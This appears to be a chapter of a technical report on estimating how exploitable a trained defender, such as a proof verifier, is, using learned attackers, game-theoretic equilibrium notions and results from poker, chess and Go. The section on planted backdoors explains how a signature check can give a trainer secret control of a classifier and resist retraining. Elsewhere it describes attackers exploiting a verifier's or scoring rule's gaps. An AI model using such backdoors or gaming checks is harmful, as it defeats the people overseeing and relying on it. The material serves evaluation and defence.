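If every entry is within η of its true value, the equilibrium computed from the estimated table is nearly an equilibrium of the true restricted game. No attack in the table earns more than the estimated value plus η, and no verifier in it holds the attacker below the estimated value minus η. The exploitability within the restricted game is therefore at most 2η, or 0.16 in this example. Halving η takes four times as many games, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 64,500 games per cell.

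The operator can assess the final defender without the whole table by freezing the defender and the best attack found against it, then playing new games between the two. With 20,000 games, one five-hundredth of the number that filled the table, the observed success rate falls more than 0.011 below the true rate with probability at most 1%. The games should be new because the oracle or the operator may have picked this attack out of several for its high score. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck, so measured exploitability can exceed the true value.

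If the attack succeeds in 2% of those 20,000 games, then with 99% confidence the defender's worst-case loss is at most 3.1% plus the attacker's shortfall. A million more games against the same attack would narrow the sampling margin to about 0.15 percentage points but would not reduce the shortfall.

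## Equilibrium relative to the attacker's resources

PSRO can halt because neither oracle has found a better reply, even though one exists. The final pair is then not an equilibrium of the full game, but it may be an equilibrium of a smaller game in which each side can switch only to strategies that its own training can find. Researchers first made this idea precise for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network (the generator) produces fake data, such as pictures of faces, while another (the classifier) learns to tell the fakes from real data.

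*GANGs* (Oliehoek, van der Pol and colleagues, 2017) treated this contest as a zero-sum game between mixtures of networks, in which the generator corresponds to the attacker and the classifier to the defender. The game is finite because a computer stores each weight with limited precision, but it has far too many strategies for computing an exact best response to be feasible. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018), by the same group, kept the definitions and added tests with attackers of different sizes.

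### The definitions

Let S_A be the set of strategies that the attacker can compute as a best response with its limited resources, and S_D the same set for the defender. A resource-bounded best response to τ is an attack in S_A that earns at least as much against τ as any other attack in S_A. Write f_A(τ) for the one that the attacker's oracle returns, and f_D(σ) for the defender's reply to σ. The pair (σ, τ) is a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium if

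u(f_A(τ), τ) ≤ u(σ, τ) ≤ u(σ, f_D(σ))

Each side gets one call to its oracle. If neither call produces an improvement, the pair passes.

Oliehoek and colleagues run double oracle with approximate replies, which they call Parallel Nash Memory, and stop when the two sides' gains add up to zero or less. They prove that any pair at which the loop stops is a resource-bounded equilibrium. The proof requires each reply to do at least as well as every strategy in the computable set. That set includes the strategies already in the mixture, so neither gain can be negative, and both must be zero when the loop stops.

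A learned oracle can break this step. Suppose the attacker succeeds 10% of the time at the restricted equilibrium. Its new attack succeeds 15% of the time, but the defender's new verifier is poorly trained and lets attacks through 30% of the time. The gains are +5 and −20 percentage points, so the sum is negative and the loop stops, even though the attacker's oracle has found a better attack. Counting negative gains as zero, as in the previous section, prevents this.

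Oliehoek and colleagues also present their concept as formalising the idea that more computation gives a better solution. This holds if the extra computation makes both oracles accurate to within a small ε, since the resulting strategy pair is then an ε-equilibrium. Until the oracles are that accurate, more computation can give a worse solution. In the three-strategy game, oracles limited to strategy 1 stop at a resource-bounded equilibrium with a true exploitability of 2, while oracles limited to strategies 1 and 2 stop at one with a true exploitability of 4.

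### Attacking finished solutions with networks of different sizes

The 2017 paper compared its solutions with ordinary GANs mainly by plotting the fake data against the real data. The 2018 paper trained new attackers and classifiers against finished solutions and added up the gains. The main task was to imitate points drawn from nine randomly placed clusters.

In one experiment the new networks had 453 parameters in total, and the solutions they attacked varied in size. Larger mixtures from Parallel Nash Memory were generally harder to exploit. Ordinary GANs and MGANs, a variant with several generators, remained very exploitable even when they were larger.

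The other experiment kept the solutions fixed and varied the size of the networks attacking them. Even small attackers could exploit the ordinary GAN, which had 7,653 parameters. The MGAN's exploitability stayed above zero and roughly constant across attacker sizes. The Parallel Nash Memory mixture had 1,463 parameters, and its measured exploitability stayed near zero even against the largest attackers.

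Training new attackers of several sizes against the finished solutions gave the group better evidence than the algorithm halting, and it exposed a weakness in the ordinary GAN. But the attackers differed only in network size. A larger network that learns by the same method can miss the same attacks, and a low score on nine clusters of points is weak evidence about a verifier for mathematical proofs.

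### How it differs from other weakened equilibria

An ε-equilibrium limits the gain from every strategy in the full game, whereas a resource-bounded equilibrium only rules out gains from the replies that the oracles return. In the three-strategy game, halting at strategy 2 gives a resource-bounded equilibrium that is an ε-equilibrium only if ε is at least 2.

Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014), in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, define a local Nash equilibrium as a point where each player's strategy is at least as good as any other in some neighbourhood of it. They regard checking for a global equilibrium as generally intractable when payoffs have several peaks. Their sufficient conditions for a local equilibrium require only the payoffs' first and second derivatives at a single point. The definition remains in use, for example in *STON'R Converges to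 First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (2026).

For example, suppose the attacker can adjust only the length of a false proof. Two pages succeed 5% of the time, slightly shorter or longer proofs do worse, and ten pages succeed 60% of the time. An attacker that makes only small adjustments will stay at two pages. Oliehoek and colleagues avoid this problem by using mixed strategies, because a player can always move a little probability onto a distant strategy. Playing strategy 3 with probability 1% against strategy 2 immediately gains 0.02 points. So in a finite game with mixed strategies, every local equilibrium is a global one. But the player still has to find the distant strategy, and the search can get stuck.

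Cryptographers restrict deviations by running time. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) replaces a trusted mediator, who privately tells two players what to do, with a conversation between the players. The protocol is secure only against players with limited computing power, so the paper defines a computational Nash equilibrium. Both players use randomised strategies that run in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter k, such as the length of a secret key. Neither player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another polynomial-time strategy, where negligible means shrinking faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other fixed power of 1/k.

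Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, give an example of a computational equilibrium that is almost as far as possible from an ordinary equilibrium. The first player picks a secret string x and announces f(x), where f is a one-way permutation, a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The second player wins 1 point for naming x and loses 1 otherwise. With unlimited computation, the second player can always win, because exactly one string fits the announcement. If both players choose their strings at random, their strategies form a computational equilibrium in which the second player almost always loses. Its exploitability in the full game is close to 2, the difference between always losing and always winning.

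| Notion | Deviations it considers | Gain it allows | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-equilibrium | Every strategy in the full game | Up to ε | Exact or ε-accurate oracles |
| Local equilibrium | Strategies near the current one | None | Derivatives at one point |
| Computational equilibrium | Every polynomial-time strategy | A negligible amount | Proof from a hardness assumption |
| Resource-bounded equilibrium | The replies that the oracles return | None | One oracle call per side |

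A computational equilibrium holds against every efficient method, including ones nobody has invented yet, whereas a halt in PSRO shows only that one learning method, with one set of settings, failed to find a better response. Describing a defender from a halted run as "secure against bounded attackers" would suggest the broader guarantee, which the halt does not provide.

### The strategies that a learner can reach

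A reinforcement learner's computable set depends on the opponent it trains against, its starting weights and the random seed, but the definition of a resource-bounded best response treats that set as fixed.

In the 2017 experiments with GANs, the results depended strongly on the opponent. Early classifiers accepted points along narrow beams that ran from the real data far out into empty space. The next generator exploited this by putting its fake points far from the data, and stopping it then took increasingly complicated mixtures of classifiers. When Oliehoek and colleagues added random fake points throughout the area to the classifier's training data, the loop converged much faster.

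One way to define the set is to include every response the oracle might return against any opponent with any seed. The 2018 paper does this for oracles with random restarts. A resource-bounded best response must then be the best member of a very large set, and a single training run is not guaranteed to find it. For example, an attack the learner found in round 3 may do better against the round-20 defender than the attack it finds in round 20.

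The set could instead include only the policy that the oracle returns against this particular opponent with this particular seed. That policy is then trivially the best in the set. The theorem still holds, but it adds nothing to the training log, which already records that the oracle ran once and found no improvement. So a halted run is, strictly, an equilibrium of a game in which each side can switch only to its earlier strategies or to the one policy that its last training run produced.

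Under this reading, whether a defender passes also depends on the random seed. If one seed in ten leads to a better attack, the same defender passes nine tests out of ten. Oliehoek and colleagues used random starting weights in their experiments, so when a reply failed to improve, they discarded it and continued until they had run a preset number of rounds.

### Exploitability as a function of budget

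A single verdict of "equilibrium" therefore hides too much. It is more informative to freeze the defender and ask how much an attacker gains as its budget grows. Choose an attack method, including its network, learning algorithm and access to the defender. Let â_B be the best attack it has found after spending B, or the attacker's old mixture σ if it has found nothing better. Define

L(B) = average over random seeds of u(â_B, τ)

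exploitability at attacker budget B = [L(B) − v'] + defender's gain

where the defender's gain comes from its own oracle at a fixed budget and does not depend on B. Someone who deploys the defender needs only L(B), the loss curve. The curve never falls as B grows, because the attacker keeps its best attack, and it never rises above the worst-case loss. The distance between the two is the attacker's average shortfall at that budget. The distance need not shrink to zero, since a method that cannot represent the best attack will not find it at any budget.

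The 2018 tests give a rough curve of this kind, with network size in place of the budget B. In other settings, B could be training episodes, computing time or money.

A flat stretch of the curve is weak evidence that it stays flat at larger budgets. Suppose an attacker tries answers at random, and one in a million is an exploit that works every time once the attacker knows it, while all the others fail. After 10,000 tries, the attacker has a 1% chance of having found the exploit, so L(B) is 0.01. It rises to 0.63 after a million tries and 0.95 after three million. An operator who runs one test of 10,000 tries has a 99% chance of seeing no successful attack.

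The attacker's budget has to cover the search for an attack, because running one may take almost no computation. Gradwohl and colleagues run into this problem when they try to require an equilibrium after every possible announcement in the guessing game. For any given f(x), some very fast program wins by printing the right x, even if nobody knows which program it is. Likewise, if a fixed verifier accepts some wrong answer, a one-line program can print that answer. In both cases a fast attack exists, but finding one may take a lot of computation.

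### A defender with a planted backdoor

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that the gap between the worst-case loss and the loss curve of every efficient attacker can be almost total. In the paper's setting, a client pays someone else to train a classifier. A dishonest trainer returns a classifier that appears to work normally, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can slightly change any input to get whichever output it wants.

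The general construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but producing a valid signature without the secret key is infeasible. The trainer adds a signature check to an honest classifier. The check reads one part of the input as a message and another part as a signature on that message. One bit of the message specifies the output the trainer wants. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns that output. Otherwise it returns the honest classifier's output. With signatures of n bits, the trainer has to change at most n + 1 bits of the input.

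Suppose the classifier is a verifier, and an answer has room for the signature in places that don't affect its meaning, such as spacing. Suppose also that the best possible attack on the honest verifier succeeds 2% of the time. An efficient attacker without the key cannot find an input on which the two verifiers differ, except with negligible probability, so it succeeds at most about 2% of the time against the backdoored one. If the honest verifier is at a resource-bounded equilibrium, the backdoored verifier is too, up to a negligible difference. But an attacker with the key can succeed with the first answer they submit, so the worst-case loss is 100%.

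The theorem behind this example assumes that secure signature schemes exist, which follows from the existence of one-way functions. Under this assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart with two properties. First, no polynomial-time algorithm that can only query the classifier can distinguish a backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage. Second, seeing backdoored inputs does not help anyone who lacks the key make new ones. The second guarantee is relative to the honest classifier, since any weakness an attacker could find there is also present in the backdoored one.

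The theorem does not cover inspection of the classifier's code or weights. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that this may reveal the signature check, although an inspector still cannot use the check without the key. The researchers achieve full invisibility only for narrower families of models, in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the output layer. There the trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard assumptions about hard problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), no efficient test can detect the tampering, even with all the weights and training data. Unlike the signature version, this one lets anyone who sees an original input and its altered copy recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

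More training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged, whatever the training objective. The rewrite adds one layer and increases the network's size by a constant factor. Averaging the classifier's outputs over random changes to the input works better and doesn't rely on detection. It removes the effect of any alteration much smaller than those changes. The operator has to guess how large the alteration might be, and a trainer who knows the guess can plan for a larger one.

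Someone has to plant these backdoors, and the result doesn't show that ordinary training creates them by accident. But it does mean we can't generally infer that the worst-case loss is low just because every efficient attacker we could run has failed.

### Whether a bounded guarantee is enough

One could reply that the worst-case loss is the wrong target, because nobody with unlimited computation will ever attack the verifier. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

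1. All attackers together will spend at most B* on finding attacks.
2. With that budget, the test methods find attacks at least as good as those that the real attackers' methods would find.
3. The test attackers start with all the information about the defender that the real attackers have.
4. The tests used a budget of at least B* and enough random seeds to establish that L(B*) is at most some acceptable loss x.
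5. The defender stays the same after the tests.

If all five premises hold, the expected loss to the best attack that anyone finds is at most x. The first premise must cover attackers' total spending because they can share what they find. If 10,000 people each have $100 to spend and publish their results, the relevant budget is $1 million.

Cryptography shows that a guarantee of this kind can be good enough to rely on. Anyone with unlimited computation could forge a digital signature by trying every string. Goldwasser and colleagues describe earlier work by Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, who used signatures to protect a classifier. Inputs that fool their classifier may exist, but no efficient attacker can find them. In these cases the second premise rests on a mathematical problem that specialists have tried to solve for decades. For a trained verifier, it usually rests on a comparison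 with a few attack methods the operator happened to try.

Real attackers may have more compute than expected, use other methods or have ideas that no learner would reach. Extra compute is the easiest of these to allow for, because the operator can test at 100 times the expected budget. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, that margin lasts about 13 years. Operators should not assume that an attack needs as much compute as the defender's training, because successful attackers in Go have needed only a fraction of the compute that trained their victims.

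A budget margin protects much less against an attacker with a new method. If the toy verifier checks only arithmetic and citations, a learner that varies arithmetic errors can run for years without success, while a person who notices that the verifier doesn't check assumptions will succeed at the first attempt. The backdoor is the extreme case, because no feasible increase in the test budget makes up for not having the key.

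The best reply is to give the test attackers advantages that real ones will lack. The operator can share the verifier's weights and training history with them, let them use several unrelated methods, and pay people to look for weaknesses by hand. An outsider with less information would then need a considerably better idea to do more damage. The operator can also guard against planted backdoors by controlling the training process, including the source of its random numbers. These measures make the second and third premises more plausible, but the second remains a forecast about methods nobody has tried.

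An operator who accepts that forecast should state the budget and the methods along with the loss. The operator might report that "two learning methods and a team of five people, with access to the weights and $50,000 of compute, found no attack that succeeded more than 3% of the time." A buyer can compare that claim with the attackers they expect, and one who expects a criminal group with $5 million can see that the test's budget was too small.

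## How much exploitability learned attackers miss where the true value is known

A few games are small or regular enough for researchers to compute an exact best response to a fixed defender. In these games, they can run a learned attacker against the same defender and measure how far the attacker's payoff falls below that of the exact best response.

### Training an attacker against a frozen defender

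*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes a general way to measure what a learned attacker can win. The method freezes the defender, as in PSRO, so that the attacker can treat it as part of its environment. After training, the attacker plays the defender, and its average winnings are reported as a lower bound on the defender's worst-case loss. Measured exploitability is the sum of the attacker's winnings on each of the two sides.

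Their attacker works like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing itself. Before each move, it simulates several hundred continuations of the game. A neural network suggests which moves to try and estimates the value of the positions where simulations stop. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search favored and the game's final result, which improves later searches.

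In card games, the attacker can't see the defender's cards. But it has the defender's policy, so it can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each hidden hand is, given the defender's actions so far. Each simulation draws a hand from those probabilities. If the search started from the real hidden hand, the attacker would have information that no legal player has, and its winnings would no longer be a lower bound on exploitability. The method needs full access to the defender's policy and a list of hidden states short enough to store.

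### Tests in two small games

Timbers and colleagues compared this attacker with exact best responses in Leduc poker and in Liar's Dice, a game in which players make rising claims about all the dice while seeing only their own. In each game they used two defenders, one that chose its moves uniformly at random and one trained for 100,000 episodes with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

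| Game | Defender | True exploitability | Found by the neural attacker | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
| Liar's Dice | Random | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |

They also tested a version that stored its estimates in a table, with one entry per situation, against the random players. In Leduc poker this version found 4.72 of the 4.74. Nearly all of the neural version's shortfall there came from the network, which has to generalise from one situation to another. A table can't be used in games with too many situations to list.

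The A2C agents were slightly more exploitable than random play in both games. A match against a very good opponent would not have revealed how exploitable they were. A nearly perfect equilibrium strategy won 0.72 points per game from the Leduc agent, about 30% of what a best response would have won. An equilibrium strategy makes a poor test attacker because it limits its own losses and is not designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

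Where exact calculation is possible, it is also much faster. Timbers and colleagues report that computing an exact best response in Leduc poker takes 30 millionths of a second, while their learned one takes 150 seconds, so the small games are useful only for calibrating the learned method.

### Local best response and the hold'em comparison

Texas hold'em is a harder test. Each player holds two private cards, and five public cards appear in stages over four rounds of betting. Bet sizes are fixed in the limit version, while in the no-limit version a player can bet any number of their remaining chips. Researchers already had a simple, non-learning attacker for this game, which Lisý and Bowling (2016) call local best response in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*.

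Local best response tracks the probability of each of the 1,326 two-card hands the defender might hold. After each of the defender's actions, it updates those probabilities by looking up how often the defender would take that action with each hand. To choose its own move, it looks one action ahead and assumes that the defender may fold immediately, and that otherwise both players will check or call until the end of the hand.

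Suppose the pot is P and the attacker has nothing to call. Let f be the probability that the defender folds to a bet of size b, and w the attacker's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. Then

value of betting b = f·P + (1 − f)·[w·(P + b) − (1 − w)·b]

With 10 chips in the pot, a bet of 10, a fold probability of f = 0.4 and a chance of winning when called of w = 0.45, the bet is worth 4 + 0.6 × 3.5 = 6.1 chips. If the attacker has a 55% chance of winning across all the hands the defender could hold, checking is worth 5.5 chips, so it bets. Its assumption about the rest of the hand is usually wrong, but its average winnings are still a lower bound on exploitability, because it plays real hands with legal moves, however crudely it chooses them.

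Timbers and colleagues ran their learned attacker and local best response against three deliberately bad players whose exploitability is known. The values are in big blinds per game, summed over the two seats. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.

| Defender | True exploitability | Learned attacker | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 (100%) | 1.50 (99.7%) |
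| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 (69%) | 2.31 (99%) |
| Random | 8.80 | 8.71 (99%) | 5.69 (65%) |

These results are labelled limit hold'em in the caption but no-limit in the accompanying text, and the numbers fit limit. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues computed exact losses in limit hold'em of 0.75 big blinds per hand for a player who always folds and 1.163 for one who always calls (*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, 2011). Doubling these to cover both seats gives 1.50 and 2.33. In no-limit hold'em with the usual stack of 200 big blinds, Lisý and Bowling put the always-caller's loss at about 50 big blinds per hand.

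The 69% is the most worrying entry because the best attack on an always-caller in limit hold'em is simple. It is to bet whenever you are more likely to win than to lose. The opponent never folds or raises, so you can judge each bet on its own. The learned attacker still missed almost a third of that strategy's value. Local best response found nearly all of it because it assumes the opponent will call to the end, which is true here. That assumption is false against the random player, and Timbers and colleagues say that winning the full amount from that player takes several steps of lookahead.

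Each score is a lower bound on the same quantity, so the larger of the two is also a lower bound. The larger score is about 99% of the true exploitability for both the always-caller and the random player, although each method alone missed about a third of the exploitability of one of them. Taking the larger score helps only when the two methods fail against different defenders.

Such percentages are unreliable as correction factors. Dividing the learned attacker's score against the random player by 0.69, its calibration from the always-caller, gives an exploitability of 12.6 big blinds, but the true figure is 8.80.

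### What exact calculation showed in limit hold'em

Computing exact exploitability used to be impractical for real poker programs. Limit hold'em has about 9 × 10^17 game states, and visiting each one once at three billion per second would take ten years. Johanson and colleagues avoided this by traversing only the public events (the bets and the face-up cards). At each point they tracked the probabilities of all the opponent's possible hands together, instead of repeating the work for every hand the best responder might hold. They also merged situations that differ only by swapping suits, and split the rest into 24,570 independent pieces. The calculation took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

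They applied it to seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Because players alternate seats, a program's worst-case loss per hand is half its exploitability. This loss ranged from 0.135 to 0.422 big blinds. For comparison, a strong professional aims to win at least 0.05 per hand, and folding every hand loses 0.75.

Match results had barely reflected this spread. The program that ranked first in the competition had a worst-case loss of 0.300. It beat the least exploitable program, whose worst-case loss was 0.135, by 0.003 per hand, and it beat another program, whose worst-case loss was 0.399, by only 0.009 per hand.

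The programs' designers had solved a simplified game that treats similar hands as the same hand, then used the solution in the full game. This restricts the game by merging situations, whereas double oracle restricts it by listing strategies, but it raises the same issue. Johanson and colleagues tracked two such solutions over billions of iterations of the solving algorithm. Exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the full game it fell quickly at first and then rose slowly for the rest of the run, which they describe as a form of overfitting. An operator who measured exploitability only in the simplified game would have kept the solver running and made the program more exploitable in the full game.

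Johanson and colleagues tested four ways of grouping hands, and with each one, solving a larger simplified game gave a lower worst-case loss in the full game. Earlier work on a toy poker game had found cases where refining the simplification made the result much more exploitable. Johanson and colleagues saw no sign that this is common in limit hold'em.

They also doubt that an opponent who did not know a program's complete strategy in advance could win as much as the best response does. The exact figure assumes the attacker has that knowledge.

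### What local best response showed in no-limit hold'em

The no-limit game used in the competition has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many for this calculation, so Lisý and Bowling used local best response instead. They applied it to two of the University of Alberta's past entries, both called Hyperborean, and to the programs that came second and third in 2016. Less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated that year's top three in their matches.

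Local best response won more than three big blinds per hand from each of the four programs. With 97.5% confidence, each program's worst-case loss was above 3.18 big blinds per hand, more than four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. The programs were close to the best of their day. Matches among them had not exposed the weakness, probably in part because they were all built in much the same way.

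How much the attacker found depended heavily on how Lisý and Bowling set it up.

| Moves allowed to the attacker | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot (second) | Act1 (third) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only, all rounds | 1.05 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 56 bet sizes as well, all rounds | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 2.43 |
| 56 bet sizes as well, last two rounds only | 5.06 | 4.68 | 3.76 | 3.30 |

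With an exact best response, extra options can never lower the score, because the attacker can ignore them. But this attacker won less against both versions of Hyperborean when it was given 56 bet sizes in every round. The drop was clear for the 2013 version and barely larger than the sampling error for the 2014 one. Lisý and Bowling explain that the attacker is greedy. It bets heavily as soon as a bet looks profitable, before it has learned much about the defender's hand, and often makes the defender fold when the pot would have grown. When they made it check or call through the first two rounds, its winnings from Hyperborean 2013 rose from 0.62 to 5.06.

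An operator who had tried only the middle setting would have reported a worst-case loss of "at least 0.62", which would have been true but would have made the program look slightly better than one that always folds. When a bound changes this much with the attacker's settings, the operator should assume that untried settings would change it further.

Lisý and Bowling's last program is the closest this literature comes to a direct test of a restricted equilibrium. It used complete information about the cards, with no grouping, but its designers had solved a game with only four moves: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. An exact best response within those moves was feasible and won only 0.09 big blinds per hand, so the program was close to an equilibrium of its restricted game. When the attacker used other bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won at least 2.40. With four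 new sizes instead of all 56, it still won 1.85.

Local best response can also fail badly against the same program. When restricted to the program's own four moves, it lost 0.54 per hand, while the true best response under that restriction wins 0.09. Taken as a measure of exploitability, the loss would suggest that the program has nothing to exploit.

### Chess and Go

Timbers and colleagues also tested their learned attacker on AlphaZero-style agents they had trained themselves. The true exploitability of these agents is unknown, but there is some outside evidence about what an attacker should have found.

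In chess, a learned attacker played against versions of one agent saved at different points in its training. It learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps but found no exploit against versions from 100,000 steps onwards. Plotting these results as a curve makes the agent look as if it soon became unexploitable.

But the agent was weak, by their own account. Without search, its network could not beat the chess engine Stockfish at level 0, and with search it beat level 5 but no higher level. The higher levels of Stockfish were therefore very probably better attacks than any the trained attacker found. If so, the failure to find an exploit after 100,000 steps was a false negative, which testing the agent against Stockfish, a free program, could have revealed.

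Timbers and colleagues blame a lack of winning games, because the attacker's network started from random weights and never won often enough to learn how to win. They suggest starting it from a network already trained to predict the results of the agent's games against itself. The attacker was also handicapped because its search modelled the agent by its raw network alone, while the real agent also searched. Three separate runs gave similar results, so repeating the procedure did not help. They did not tune the attacker's settings for these games because each experiment occupied 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day.

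In Go, by contrast, the attacker learned to beat the agent reliably, even though this agent was much stronger. The agent's network won every game against two established Go programs, Pachi and GNU Go, without using search. The attacker succeeded however much search the agent used, but it took longer to find the exploit when the agent searched more.

The exploit depended on how the game was scored. Human players remove "dead" stones, which could not have escaped capture, before counting the score, but most computer versions of Go skip this step. The attacker played on until the board was almost full and both sides passed. It won under the computer scoring, although the agent would have won under human scoring. The agent's network predicted a certain win until the end, probably because such positions had rarely occurred late in its training games.

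The attack was legitimate under the rules the software enforced, and the agent's worst-case loss under those rules was close to total. The same games provide little evidence of how well it plays under human rules. Exploitability is always measured against a particular payoff function, and a learned attacker will readily find where that function differs from what the designers meant.

For games like these, Timbers and colleagues argue that exploitability is too blunt a measure. A strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play has the same worst-case loss as one who always resigns. They propose measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win. This is the same loss curve as before, and their chess result shows that a long flat stretch in it can reflect a poor starting point for the attacker.

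### Measurements since 2025

Until recently, researchers who wanted to measure the exact exploitability of deep-learning methods had to use games about the size of Leduc poker. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) introduces fast exact calculations for five larger games. Four are versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves, and the fifth is a form of Liar's Dice. Each has between 6 and 27 million information states (distinct situations as a player sees them), and the calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

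They then ran seven learning algorithms, including PSRO, 7,000 times in total. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings and reran the best five with new random seeds. PSRO was "largely noncompetitive" and did poorly in three of the five games. In one version of Hex, several of its settings reached an exact equilibrium with some seeds but not others. Simpler methods, in which a policy improves gradually by playing against itself, did best.

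This is evidence about PSRO on a fixed budget, not about what it achieves once its oracles stop finding improvements. Every run ended after 10 million steps, and preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original PSRO, which has dozens of variants, and they warn that better settings may exist outside the range they searched. Still, in Hex, the same algorithm with the same settings produced both equilibria and exploitable strategies, and an operator without the exact calculation would have needed a good attacker to tell them apart.

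The new games would also test learned attackers much better than Leduc poker does. Rudolph and colleagues point out that small games reward precise play in a few recurring situations, whereas a policy in a large game must handle vast numbers of situations it never saw in training. Their point is about training players, but it applies equally to training attackers, and it is a reason to doubt that the shares of 86% to 97% would hold in larger games. Someone could now freeze a PSRO strategy in one of these games, train an attacker against it, and compare the attacker's winnings with the exact value a minute later.

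When exploitability hasn't been calculated exactly, researchers can still report how well their trained attackers did. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Solly to play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on how often a digit appears across all their hands. To estimate Solly's exploitability, they saved versions of it at successive points in training and trained a new attacker against each fixed version for a million steps. In the three-player game, where each attacker faced two copies of Solly, the attacker's average reward per round fell from about 1.0 against an early version to about 0.25 against later ones, out of a maximum of 2.

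Dewey and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound. The fall from 1.0 to 0.25 therefore doesn't prove that Solly became harder to exploit, since its remaining weaknesses may only have become harder to find within a million steps, as apparently happened in chess. They also tried a network with hidden layers four times as large, and it did no better. Network size is therefore unlikely to be the limiting factor, but the larger network used the same learning algorithm, which could be. In the two-player game, where Solly also played experts with decades of experience, the attacker won 56% of 1,000 hands. The humans won 52% of their hands, but they played only 100, too few for a meaningful comparison.

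In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, Li, Wang and Jin (2026) study systems of up to 10,000 agents that follow a common policy, and define exploitability as what one agent could gain by deviating from it. They search for the best deviation with two reinforcement-learning algorithms (REINFORCE and PPO) and a simple rule that looks one step ahead, and keep the largest gain of the three. Taking the largest gain is the sound way to combine attackers, and including one that doesn't learn is sensible after the hold'em results. They report exploitability below 0.02 on two benchmarks and below 0.05 on a third, on a scale they say runs from 0 to 1.

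Li and colleagues call their figure a "tight lower bound", but only an exact value or an upper bound can establish that it is tight. Their scale also makes the numbers look smaller than they are. They divide the gain by r·H/(1 − γ), where r is the largest reward per step, H the number of steps and γ the discount factor. By their definition, a discounted return over H steps can't exceed the smaller of r·H and r/(1 − γ). One of the two benchmarks with a value below 0.02 has 50 steps, so if its returns follow that definition, no deviation there could score above 0.04.

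Using several attackers also helps only if they are really different. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, trained strategies against the best of ten candidate replies. At first, only the best candidate learned at each step. In some games one candidate pulled ahead and the other nine never improved, so there was effectively only one attacker. To address this, they let every candidate learn at every step, with more weight on the better ones. When the defender is already finished, the operator can instead give each attacker its own full training run and compare their winnings at the end.

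## Why a learned attacker can miss an exploit that exists

Training can fail to find an existing exploit in at least six ways, and each leaves different evidence. Rerunning the attacker with more compute will fix only some of these failures.

### Too few successes to learn from

In REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement-learning methods, each attempt changes the policy in proportion to the reward it earned, so an attempt that earns zero changes nothing.

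Suppose an exploit exists, every other attack fails, and the attacker's starting policy finds the exploit once in a million attempts. In a run of 100,000 attempts, the chance of never finding it is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%, and in that case the policy does not change. Later successes come faster. If each success doubles the probability of trying the exploit, the first takes a million attempts on average, the second 500,000, and the third 250,000. All of them together take about two million, so the first accounts for about half of the total.

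Many algorithms for training language models compare a group of attempts and reinforce those that beat the group's average. If every attempt scores zero, none beats the average and the model learns nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this problem in a 14-billion-parameter model that was learning to fix bugs in real software. After several changes stabilized training, the average reward stayed flat at about 0.18, only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model gained no new ability to fix bugs. The average reward can therefore be well above zero even when there are few or no useful successes, so an operator should count successful attacks separately.

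Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether better algorithms get past this barrier. They gave a small language model a graph with ten branches of ten nodes and asked for the path from the centre to a given tip. The model never found a correct path on its own. Four training methods all left its success rate at zero, including one that encourages varied answers and two that reward individual steps. The step rewards failed because they measure how much a step changes the chance of eventual success, and that chance was zero before and after every step. Running those two methods about five times longer made no difference. On graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with about 20% success, all four methods worked.

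Prakash and Buvanesh overcame the barrier by mixing in an equal share of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, without changing the algorithm. An operator can run a similar test on an attacker that has seen no successes by adding weaker defenders to its training, such as early verifiers or a verifier with one check switched off. If the attacker then starts to beat the strong defender too, the missing reward was the problem. If it still fails, the result is less informative, because the weaker defenders may not have taught the right skill. When the added graphs had only two branches, or branches only two nodes long, the model learned them but still failed on the hard graphs.

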